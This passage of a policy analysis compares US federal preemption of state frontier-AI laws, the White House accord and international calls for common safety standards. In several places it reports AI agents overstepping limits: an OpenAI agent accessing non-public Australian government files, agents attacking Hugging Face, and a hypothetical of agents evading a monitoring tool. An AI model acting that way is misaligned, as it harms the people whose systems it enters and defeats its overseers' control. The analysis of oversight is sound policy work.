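According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill preempting state AI laws before he persuaded Trahan. Trahan wrote that she supported it because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. Many of her allies were unhappy. The Democratic co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the June draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", and ARI ran advertisements against preemption in her home state of Massachusetts. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American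 union federation, rejecting any attempt to "tie the hands of states" that were trying to protect workers.

In July Trahan was still praising "a single, clear national standard", but she changed course after the November election. According to Politico, as cited by Lau and colleagues, her new version would make the federal law a floor by preempting only state laws that are less stringent. It would also expand incident reporting.

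Rep. Jay Obernolte had not signed on by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him. His office presented the July bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state regulations, and a federal minimum that states could exceed would give up that uniformity. Democrats could pass Trahan's version in the new House without Republican votes. In the Senate, they would need at least four Republicans to overcome a filibuster, and the bill would then need President Trump's signature, so Trahan may still have to compromise with Obernolte's side.

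### The Massachusetts rule under a ceiling and a floor

The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026) shows what stricter state rules could require. A large frontier developer would have to publish a report on its models' catastrophic risks at least every 180 days. An independent evaluator with access to the company's most capable models would assess those risks itself at least every 120 days. The evaluator would also say whether it disagreed with the company's report, assess how far the models could automate AI research, and publish its findings within 30 days of giving them to the company. A separate annual audit would check compliance.

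The Massachusetts evaluation covers more than the Illinois audit. Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of state policy, compared the audit to an annual car inspection and the evaluation to taking the engine apart and putting it back together (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). Anthropic supports the rule, while Google and OpenAI oppose it (The Information, *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*). The state Senate passed the rule as part of an economic development bill, which went to a conference committee with the state House in September. Negotiators had not agreed on the bill by early November (Boston 25 News, *Mass. ‘Future Booth’ gives residents a direct line to lawmakers*).

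Suppose that Massachusetts enacts the rule after the FRONTIER Act becomes law, and that the rule applies to Birch and Cedar, the hypothetical large and very large developers from the previous section.

| | Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced | Under a federal floor |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts evaluation | Barred | Allowed |
| Birch | Annual compliance audit only | Annual compliance audit, plus at least three risk evaluations a year |
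| Cedar | Annual compliance audit, plus an IVO report at least every six months | The same, plus at least three risk evaluations a year |

The ceiling on state rules affects Birch the most. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists third-party auditing and independent verification among the subjects on which states could not impose new duties, so Massachusetts could not require the evaluation. Federal law would not require Birch to have one either, because only very large developers would need an IVO. An auditor would check that Birch had followed its own framework, but nobody outside the company would have to judge whether its models were dangerous.

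The U.S. House of Representatives bill would require Cedar to have an IVO, though possibly not for some time. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and a very large developer must then retain an IVO within a year of the first suitable licence. If the Act became law on 1 March 2027, the rules would be due on 28 August. If the first licence followed on 1 December, Cedar would have until December 2028 to hire an IVO, whose first report could come as late as June 2029. The Massachusetts evaluations would start in 2027, but if the ban on state rules applied from enactment, Cedar could go more than two years without any compulsory outside assessment of its models' risks.

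### Who decides which law is stricter

A floor requires someone to compare state and federal law, which can be difficult. Massachusetts is clearly stricter on frequency, with an interval of 120 days rather than six months. But a federal IVO needs a licence and can trigger an emergency order against a model, while Massachusetts could not use its evaluators' findings to halt development. The federal system might therefore be stricter overall, and a court that compared the two laws as a whole could strike down the Massachusetts rule.

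Comparing state and federal rules provision by provision would avoid this. Massachusetts could keep its more frequent evaluations but would lose any deadline for reporting incidents longer than the federal 72 hours, such as the 15 days in an earlier version of its bill.

The wording of a federal law also matters. If Congress preserved state laws that were "more protective", OpenAI could argue that the Massachusetts rule does not qualify, since the company says the evaluations would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people from the risks lawmakers fear. A judge would have to predict which rule leads to less harm. "Less stringent", the test reported for Trahan's revision, is easier to apply because a judge would only have to assess how much the law requires of the company.

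Unless the statute named someone else, courts would make these decisions, and a case could take years. Congress could give the job to the Under Secretary, but an administration that opposed state AI laws could then use the comparison to get rid of them. A better option is to define the test in detail. For example, the medical-privacy rules under HIPAA, a 1996 federal health law, preserve state privacy laws that are "more stringent" and list what qualifies, such as giving patients greater access to their own records.

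### Patchwork and cost

The strongest objection to a floor is that it would leave companies with more than one set of rules. Fowler told Ryan that inconsistency "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion." Matt Schruers of CCIA, the technology trade group, similarly warned at the December panel that states could define AI products differently.

The burden of the patchwork would depend on whether one action can satisfy several laws. Deadlines are easy to combine, since a company that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets a 15-day deadline. Evaluations could be combined too. Cedar might use one organisation that meets both sets of independence rules for its federal and Massachusetts assessments, and a single report every 120 days could cover both. It would then file about three reports a year instead of five. Definitions and forms are harder to combine. Two states that define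 an incident differently could require two investigations of the same event without making either state safer.

Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, argued at the same panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections. States would then have less reason to add their own, and courts could deal with direct conflicts under ordinary preemption law. This would probably remove most of the patchwork of state laws, but only if Congress was willing to pass a strong law.

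There is little evidence on what compliance costs. Critics of the Massachusetts bill say it would raise costs and drive AI companies away, but they have not given figures for frontier rules. If an evaluation cost $5 million, a made-up but generous figure, three a year would cost $15 million. That is 3% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and about 0.1% for Cedar.

Delay could burden companies more than fees. The Massachusetts amendment does not make a company wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, so the slower releases OpenAI warns of would not follow directly from the text. Evaluations would still take up safety staff's time and require outside experts, who are in short supply. The amendment tells the state's attorney general to support new evaluation organisations, which suggests that legislators expect a shortage. If several states each required their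 own evaluations, the same few experts would have to do them all and might do each one less thoroughly.

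## The case for light national rules and no global governance

The Trump administration also wants Congress to override state AI laws, but it would replace them with much less than the FRONTIER Act would. It opposes creating either a federal or an international AI regulator. Its officials have explained their reasons mostly in speeches to foreign governments, which they hope to dissuade from building global institutions.

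### Answering to a nation's own voters

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control" for superintelligence, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. "The American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf," he said, and he urged other governments to do the same for their own people. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had asked the same meeting for international cooperation.

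There is a serious democratic argument against global AI governance. Americans who dislike a federal AI rule can vote out the people who made it, but they could not vote out the officials of a global regulator, who would answer to nearly 200 governments. Safety rules also involve value judgements, such as how much risk to accept for faster medical progress, and countries can reasonably disagree about these judgements.

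No international body has any power over AI developers today, and none could gain it over American developers without US consent. Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* quotes Kratsios warning that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance". Voluntary codes sometimes acquire legal force. But the foreign rules that already bind American developers are in the EU's AI Act, which European legislators passed to regulate their own market, roughly as Kratsios told other governments to do.

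The argument is harder to apply inside the United States, because elected legislatures passed the California, New York and Illinois laws that the administration wants to override. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) answers that AI development is "inherently interstate" and affects foreign policy and national security, so the whole country should decide. That is a good reason for Congress to act, but Trump was still opposing federal legislation on AI developers in late September, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Voters don't seem to want light rules either. More than seven in ten preferred candidates who back stricter AI guardrails in a Quinnipiac poll cited by Eastland (2026) in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*.

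### The race with China

Trump's own objection is mainly about competition. He has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold the United States back against China. In his September speech to the UN General Assembly, he said that the United States was ahead "by a lot" and that whoever wins in superintelligence wins overall. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, he told leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He then said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026).

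Suppose the United States is eight months ahead of China in AI and a global body requires six months of testing before any release. If both countries comply, the gap stays the same. If China signs up but secretly skips the tests, the American lead shrinks to two months. American companies would find it harder to cheat because they face whistleblowers, a free press and lawsuits. A global rule could therefore put the country most likely to obey it at the greatest disadvantage.

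This argument is strong against long compulsory delays that nobody can verify, but much weaker against other safety rules. Publishing a safety framework or reporting an incident within 72 hours, for example, does not delay a release. A large lead also makes a delay less risky, so Trump's claim that the US is far ahead weakens his conclusion. The problem would also be smaller if other countries could detect cheating.

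The administration does deal with Beijing directly. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* reports that after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the two governments agreed on a way to communicate about AI incidents. Trump objects to international bodies with authority over AI, which doesn't rule out bilateral talks.

### "Innovation sovereignty"

Other countries may worry that, without global rules, they will depend on technology they cannot control. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic growth, energy and the environment, offered them an alternative on 25 June 2026 at a Washington summit of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on the AI supply chain. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he criticised "digital sovereignty", the idea that a country should build and control every layer of its technology at home, and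 proposed "innovation sovereignty" instead. On this view, a country is sovereign if it can contribute to the next breakthroughs, which it does best by letting its companies specialise and trade with trusted partners.

Helberg, who was presenting a Declaration on AI Opportunity, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, said more than 20 countries supported the initiative. He also dismissed the "myth" that global AI governance was developing in the UN or the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, a body China has proposed. A *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has similar aims. Its signatories express a "desire" to promote entrepreneurship and innovation, which conveys an attitude to regulation more than it sets a standard.

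Kratsios had made much the same offer in New Delhi in February. He said real AI sovereignty means "owning and using best-in-class technology" for a country's own people, without first trying to become self-sufficient, as quoted in The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. He was speaking at a session on American AI exports, so this was partly a sales pitch. It may be good advice for a country that could never afford to train a frontier model. But a country that followed it could regulate only how people use the models it buys, and would rely on American rules or American companies for safety during training.

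### Rules that come too early

Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States would pursue "permissionless innovation", in which companies do not need approval before trying something new. The case for this is that nobody yet has a reliable way to measure how dangerous a model is. A law passed now could require today's tests, and companies would keep working to pass them even after researchers had found better ones.

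AI policy goes out of date quickly. In September, according to Duball, House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological advances and a lack of consensus had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in a House task force's December 2024 report on AI. International rules could be slower still. UN experts first met to discuss state behaviour in cyberspace in 2004 but did not produce their 11 voluntary norms until 2015, according to The Indian Express article. The article favours an international system for AI but concedes that a process like that could not keep up.

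This argument applies to detailed tests but not to every rule. Officials could revise a test each year, as the FRONTIER Act would mandate for its minimum requirements on safety frameworks. A duty to report the theft of a model's weights doesn't depend on any test, and the reports would help regulators learn which methods work. Waiting is also risky, since the first serious harm could come before the methods mature.

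### The executive order and the March framework

The administration's domestic policy starts with Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Trump signed on 11 December 2025. In it, he complains that 50 sets of rules are hard for start-ups to follow, that some states force companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that some state laws regulate business beyond the state's borders. He calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

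The order puts pressure on states through lawsuits and federal funding, though it does not overturn any state law, as the law firm Taft points out in *Executive Order 14365*. The Justice Department had to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had to list "onerous" state laws, and states with listed laws would lose certain leftover money from BEAD, a federal programme for extending broadband. Agencies also had to consider withholding other grants from a state unless it agreed not to enforce such laws while it received the money.

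The order also tells the head of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to start considering a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. This part of the order is the closest to frontier safety, because the California, New York and Illinois laws consist largely of reporting and disclosure duties. The standard would be hard to defend in court. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court struck down the FCC's blanket ban on state net neutrality rules because Congress had not given the agency the power to impose it. The FCC's authority over AI models is even less clear than its authority over internet providers.

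The White House followed with its legislative framework on 20 March 2026. It asks Congress to bar states from regulating AI development, from penalising developers when someone else uses their models illegally, and from unduly burdening the use of AI for activities that would be lawful without it. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, and would still decide where data centres go and how state governments use AI.

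In place of the state rules, the framework offers very little on catastrophic risk. Congress would create no new rulemaking body for AI and would rely on existing regulators and "industry-led standards". National security agencies would need enough technical skill to understand frontier models, and would plan how to deal with any security concerns after consulting developers. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the framework would not require developers to publish a safety framework, report incidents or undergo audits. Although its lead sponsor is a Republican, the Act also goes against the White House's recommendation by creating an Under Secretary with the power to write rules.

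Relying on existing regulators makes sense for many uses of AI. A medical regulator understands what can go wrong with a diagnostic tool better than a general AI agency would. But no existing regulator is responsible for a model that escapes its developer's control during training, before anyone has used it.

In Government Technology's *What the New Federal AI Framework Could Mean for States*, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, praises the federal AI framework for enabling wide use of AI, while Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, calls it a "half-measure" that does not hold AI companies accountable.

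### What the $600 billion estimate assumes

The administration's allies in industry have tried to estimate the cost of state regulation. CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, published the trade group's $600 billion estimate in November 2025. Nearly all of it, $561 billion, is extra tax revenue that he expected if preemption sped up AI adoption and so raised output.

The size of the effect becomes clearer if one works backwards. The federal government collects roughly 17% of national output in tax. To raise an extra $561 billion, the economy would have to produce about $3.3 trillion more:

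$561 billion ÷ 0.17 ≈ $3.3 trillion.

That is $330 billion a year for ten years, so CCIA's figure implies that state AI laws would otherwise cost the country around 1% of its output each year. If the laws slowed adoption enough to cost half as much, the tax gain would fall to about $280 billion and the total to about $320 billion. If they did not slow adoption at all, the total would be about $40 billion.

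An effect of 1% seems very large for laws that mostly regulate particular uses of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that CCIA did not base the figure on an independent estimate. Legislators enacted only about one in nine of the 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, so most of the proposals that worried the industry never became law. Wagener published the estimate before SB 53 took effect, so he could not have measured how a frontier safety law affects adoption.

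CCIA has also opposed individual state bills, with mixed results. In May 2026 it asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI bill, arguing that the bill risked creating a "fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it.

### Can the executive branch override state law?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, supplied the administration's most developed legal theory. On 1 July 2026 it voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement based on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the agency would use Section 5 against companies that secretly steer their systems towards goals other than the ones users ask for or reasonably expect.

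In announcing the proposal, the FTC (2026) argued that federal law overrides state AI laws by implication wherever the two conflict. For example, a state might require a company to adjust an AI hiring tool so that it recommends similar shares of men and women. On the FTC's reasoning, employers expect the tool to give its most accurate ranking, so a company that changes the ranking without telling them deceives them. The state would then be requiring deception, which federal law forbids.

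The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group led by Alan Butler, argued in its response that complying with a law that protects consumers is not deceptive and that the FTC has no authority to preempt state laws (EPIC, 2026). Butler had made a similar point about the executive order in December 2025, writing that the president cannot "eliminate" state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) covers his objections to each of the administration's moves.

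EPIC's argument is stronger, partly because of the FTC's own proposal. A company can avoid a violation by telling users clearly and repeatedly that its system puts other goals first, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026). The maker of the hiring tool could therefore obey both laws by adjusting its rankings and disclosing that it does so. Congress wrote the ban on deception before the field of AI existed, which weakens any FTC argument that the state law obstructs Congress's goals. A policy statement also lacks the force of law, so a court would not have to accept the agency's view.

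Even if the theory succeeded, it would have little effect on frontier safety laws, which require companies to publish and report information but do not require them to make a model's answers less accurate. Spencer Fane (2026) adds that blocking illegal content and preventing cyberattacks would not raise problems under the statement.

The Justice Department has two other arguments that could apply more directly. The first is that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made this harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The second is that compulsory disclosure violates companies' freedom of speech. This argument is more likely to succeed, since in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) a federal appeals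 court found that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they handled hate speech and misinformation. But courts usually give governments more room to require disclosure of plain facts, such as the date on which someone stole a company's model weights, than of opinions on political matters such as hate speech.

By late November 2026 no court had ruled on the task force's or the FTC's case against state AI laws. The nearest test was in Colorado, whose 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination Trump had singled out in his order. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued, but on 14 May, before any judge ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement. EPIC complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". In July the FTC was still using the original law as its main example. Colorado shows that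 a state may retreat without a ruling, and others could do the same just to avoid the cost of fighting the federal government in court.

### The September accord

The administration relies mostly on developers' promises for frontier safety. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI's president and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the text. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies set dates for the pledges at a meeting with officials on 3 December.

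| Pledge | Who would check it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and stop models hacking other systems | The internal team and the external auditor | Plan by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that makes sure the controls work and problems get fixed | The board committee | 31 December 2026 |
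| An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work | The board committee, which receives the auditor's reports | Hired by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing |
| An independent committee of the board that oversees the teams and auditors | Nobody outside the company | Companies "aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that these meetings could raise antitrust problems. Plaintiffs have already sued, alleging that developers coordinated to slow the pace of AI.

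The accord's main advantage is speed. Each company should have an external auditor within about three months of signing, while Illinois's compulsory audits do not start until 2028. The accord also shows that the administration's attitude has changed. Trump had earlier called fears of AI doom "a hoax", Eastland reports, and his officials distrusted many outside evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI down to avoid human extinction.

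The checks are weak. An auditor would assess whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Suppose Cedar, the hypothetical large company from earlier sections, plans to test once a month whether its model can break into other systems. An auditor could pass Cedar because the tests ran on schedule, even if monthly testing was far too rare. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. None of the four pledges includes publishing the auditor's findings or sending them to the government.

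Trump defended self-policing by saying that the models are very complex and hard for outsiders to examine. They are, which is also why other governments want skilled outside evaluators. He suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days, until around 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

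The signatories did not present the accord as a complete answer. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it "a start", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". According to the accord's text, it may make sense "over time" to turn the pledges into law.

The administration announced no way to enforce the accord, though existing laws might provide one. The FTC has often acted against companies that broke public promises to consumers, and it could treat an abandoned audit as deceptive. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on the Super Intelligence Force, but Trump did not name the FTC among the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. California's SB 53 would apply more directly, making the accord's pledges legally binding in the state for any large developer that wrote them into its published safety framework. Congress would remove that option if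 it followed the March framework and barred states from regulating AI development.

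## The case for common international standards

Twenty-two political leaders published an appeal for common AI safety standards on 21 September 2026. The next day, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI. The case for common standards has three premises: harm from a frontier model crosses borders, competition discourages any one country from acting alone, and shared tests and incident reports are more useful than separate ones.

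### Why countries might act together

Harm from a frontier model can cross borders. On 23 September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and accessed non-public files, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave cross-border risk as his reason for signing the September appeal.

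The best objection to common standards is that national law can also prevent harm abroad. If American law had forced OpenAI to contain its agents better, Australia would have been safer too. Few countries train frontier models, so few would have to legislate. But Australians would then depend on a law they had no say in, and the Trump administration objects to global rules for much the same reason.

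When harm falls on everyone, each country also has less reason to prevent it. Suppose two rival countries train frontier models, and rigorous testing would cost each $2 billion in delayed sales. Each country's testing would prevent $3 billion of expected harm, half of it at home and half in the other country. A country that tests alone pays $2 billion to avoid $1.5 billion of harm at home, a loss of $500 million. If both test, each avoids $3 billion of harm and comes out $1 billion ahead.

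UN Secretary-General António Guterres has warned of a "race to the bottom" on AI safety, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Many people in the industry share this concern. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that staff from rival AI companies had asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development.

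Some leading figures in AI deny that competition leaves developers little choice. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council in September that "the race is not a law of nature." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the same meeting that his company was not locked in a race and had slowed down on its own before. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models in the week since their leaders called for a slower pace.

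Governments' behaviour is better evidence than either claim. California and the EU both passed frontier rules without waiting for their rivals. In the example above, a country would gain $500 million by testing alone if the cost of testing fell to $1 billion. Competition is therefore a good reason for countries to agree on expensive measures, such as long delays before release, but a country can adopt incident reporting on its own.

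Incident reports are more useful when countries pool them. Suppose AI agents get past the same monitoring tool twice a year in each of ten countries. Each government might attribute its two cases to chance, but anyone who saw all 20 reports would suspect the tool. With shared tests, a developer could test a model once instead of once per country, and a government with no evaluators of its own could rely on the result.

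Pooling incident reports only works if everyone counts the same things as incidents, and they currently don't. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) notes that the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident was, while no shared definition of an AI incident exists. The Australian case, in which an agent only read government files, might not count as an incident under California's SB 53, since nobody was injured, but it might under the FRONTIER Act.

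A common standard can also spread a mistake to every country at once. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the Security Council that his company had used a Chinese model to fight off OpenAI's agents because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American ones. If every country had required the American restrictions, Hugging Face could not have used a less restricted model. This is a serious argument against requiring identical safeguards everywhere, but a weak one against common methods for reporting incidents or measuring what a model can do.

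### "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models"

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the September appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Its first signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Eleven of the countries are European: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the total had reached 21 countries by the next day.

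The appeal's first signatories did not include the United States or China, the two countries that lead AI development. The other three permanent members of the Security Council, Britain, France and Russia, were also absent, as were India, Japan and South Korea.

One of the signatories' three proposals is that companies develop transparent safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks. The signatories do not say who would make the testing mandatory. A company cannot impose a legal duty on itself, so each government would presumably have to pass a law.

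Under the second proposal, governments and regional organisations would coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They would also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. This responds to a worry among poorer countries that safety rules will keep the leading countries ahead.

Under the last and most ambitious proposal, UN member states would "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring governments together when a model crosses a capability threshold. The wording is cautious, and enabling verification could mean sending the institution's own inspectors or only publishing methods for national agencies to use. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the appeal is not binding and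 specifies no thresholds. The appeal also leaves open what governments would do once they had met.

Suppose the threshold were a model that could carry out most AI research without people. The developer would be the first to know it had built one, perhaps months before releasing it. No institution could call governments together in time unless the developer had to report its results or outside evaluators were already testing the model. The third proposal would therefore work only if the first two were already working.

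Guterres welcomed the appeal, but the UN may be too slow to act on it. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, wrote after a 2025 Security Council debate on AI that many UN processes date from "an era of telegrams".

### What the Security Council heard

France convened the Security Council on 23 September to discuss AI and international security. According to Stanciuc's *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (2026), it was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Altman, Bengio, Delangue and Anthropic's Dario Amodei briefed the Council, and Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, spoke for his government.

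| Speaker | Main requests | Who would check the developers |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks; fast incident reporting; secure channels for sharing new threats | National governments, using comparable evidence |
| Amodei | A ban on using AI to make biological weapons; common tests for misuse and loss of control; notification of major incidents | States, through shared evaluation and verification systems |
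| Bengio | Proof of safety before training and before release; licences; compulsory liability insurance; a shared definition of incidents | Experts independent of the companies |
| Miliband | Rigorous testing; government access to what companies are doing; stronger defences; one set of global principles and standards | Governments, with help from bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute |

Altman and Bengio proposed similar tests but would have different people apply them. Altman said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Under his proposal, a company could judge its own evidence until a government passed a law. Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, said developers "must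 demonstrate to independent experts" that a system is safe to train and to deploy. He also wants governments to license frontier AI, as they license medicines and aircraft.

Altman also called even a 0.1% risk of catastrophe unacceptable, according to IT之家's Chinese-language account, *OpenAI CEO 奥尔特曼联合国演讲*. No current test could show that a model's risk is that low, and the FRONTIER Act's benchmark has the same problem. If companies and governments took Altman's figure literally, they could not approve any model that might plausibly cause a catastrophe.

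Altman would let each government decide how to write the standards into its own law, and he wants them to suit open and closed models and new and established companies. This is probably the version the United States could accept most easily, since it needs no global regulator. Its weakness is that governments could agree on how to measure a model's ability to design a virus and still disagree about how much ability is too much.

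Amodei's approach would require states to have evaluators capable of checking frontier models, and few do. Kenya, for example, could not currently send a team to examine Anthropic's models, and Anthropic might refuse access if it could. Most countries would have to trust someone else's evaluators, and every option has problems. Companies usually choose and pay private evaluators, while government evaluators may favour their own country's firms. An international body could be more neutral, but developers would worry about sharing trade secrets with staff from rival countries.

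Miliband relied more on the companies' cooperation. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he said the leading developers had committed to letting governments see what they are doing, and that governments should take up the offer. Governments could start quickly, but a company can withdraw its offer when the findings become awkward.

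Delangue wanted the most disclosure. He suggested making companies share full agent traces, which are records of every step an AI agent takes. Traces from the attack on Hugging Face could help other companies recognise the next one, though public traces could also teach attackers how to repeat it. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, replied for the United States that the Council should stick to sharing best practices.

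### Starting with narrow agreements

Amodei told the Council to begin with agreements that every country can support, such as the ban on using AI to make biological weapons. This is a sensible place to start because no government, whatever it thinks about regulation, wants terrorists to have a new pathogen.

Most countries have joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans biological weapons but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after signing it. A ban on using AI to make such weapons would be just as easy to sign and as hard to check. It would do more if it required governments to make developers test whether their models can help make these weapons and block that ability, because outsiders can repeat a test.

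Amodei separately called for slower AI development on 12 September and set out a sequence that starts with evaluators inside companies and ends with agreements with China. This order makes sense because evaluators inside a company can watch a model during training and learn which measurements are hard to fake. An agreement with China would need such measurements, since neither government would trust the other's claims.

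Amodei told the Council that AI could match "a country of geniuses in a data center" in one or two years, perhaps less. The UN's cyberspace norms took far longer than that. If Amodei is right, the agreement with China would have to be ready before the evaluators had learned much. Governments could save time by negotiating with China while the evaluators were still developing their methods.

### Britain's G20 presidency

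Britain plans to pursue common standards through the G20, a group of large economies that it will chair in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the General Assembly that Britain would act as an "honest broker" and work towards a single set of global principles and standards. Hughes reports in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* that Burnham drew criticism at home for not signing the Finnish and Norwegian appeal, though he said the G20 plan would bring such initiatives together.

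Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, said the government wants to stay in step with the United States because Britain's AI Security Institute has special access to American models. Britain can test models that most of the signatories cannot, and the test results could be the basis for a common standard. The same access gives Washington and the companies influence over how far Britain goes.

Burnham added detail on 30 November. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes a proposed "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

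- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third could become standards fairly easily, since a government can check whether a company filed a report or admitted an evaluator. The first is much harder because researchers don't yet have a reliable way to show that a model does what people want. None of the four includes a threshold or a penalty.

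Burnham said the AI Security Institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December, and he offered its expertise to other countries. The institute's draft should show whether Britain has tests in mind or only principles. In UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a written answer of 27 November, the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore said the government would set out its full G20 priorities after the Miami summit.

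The G20 has one large advantage over the September appeal, since the United States and China are both members. But it works by consensus, so a text that both countries accepted might contain little of substance, and its declarations are not binding.

*Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has suggested a "technology stability" board. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009 after the financial crisis and which Carney later chaired. Its members agree on standards, put them into national law themselves and review each other's progress, but the board has no legal power over banks. A similar board for AI would suit Altman's proposal and could start without a treaty. However, the financial board had American support and followed a crisis that had already cost its members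 a great deal.

### China's position

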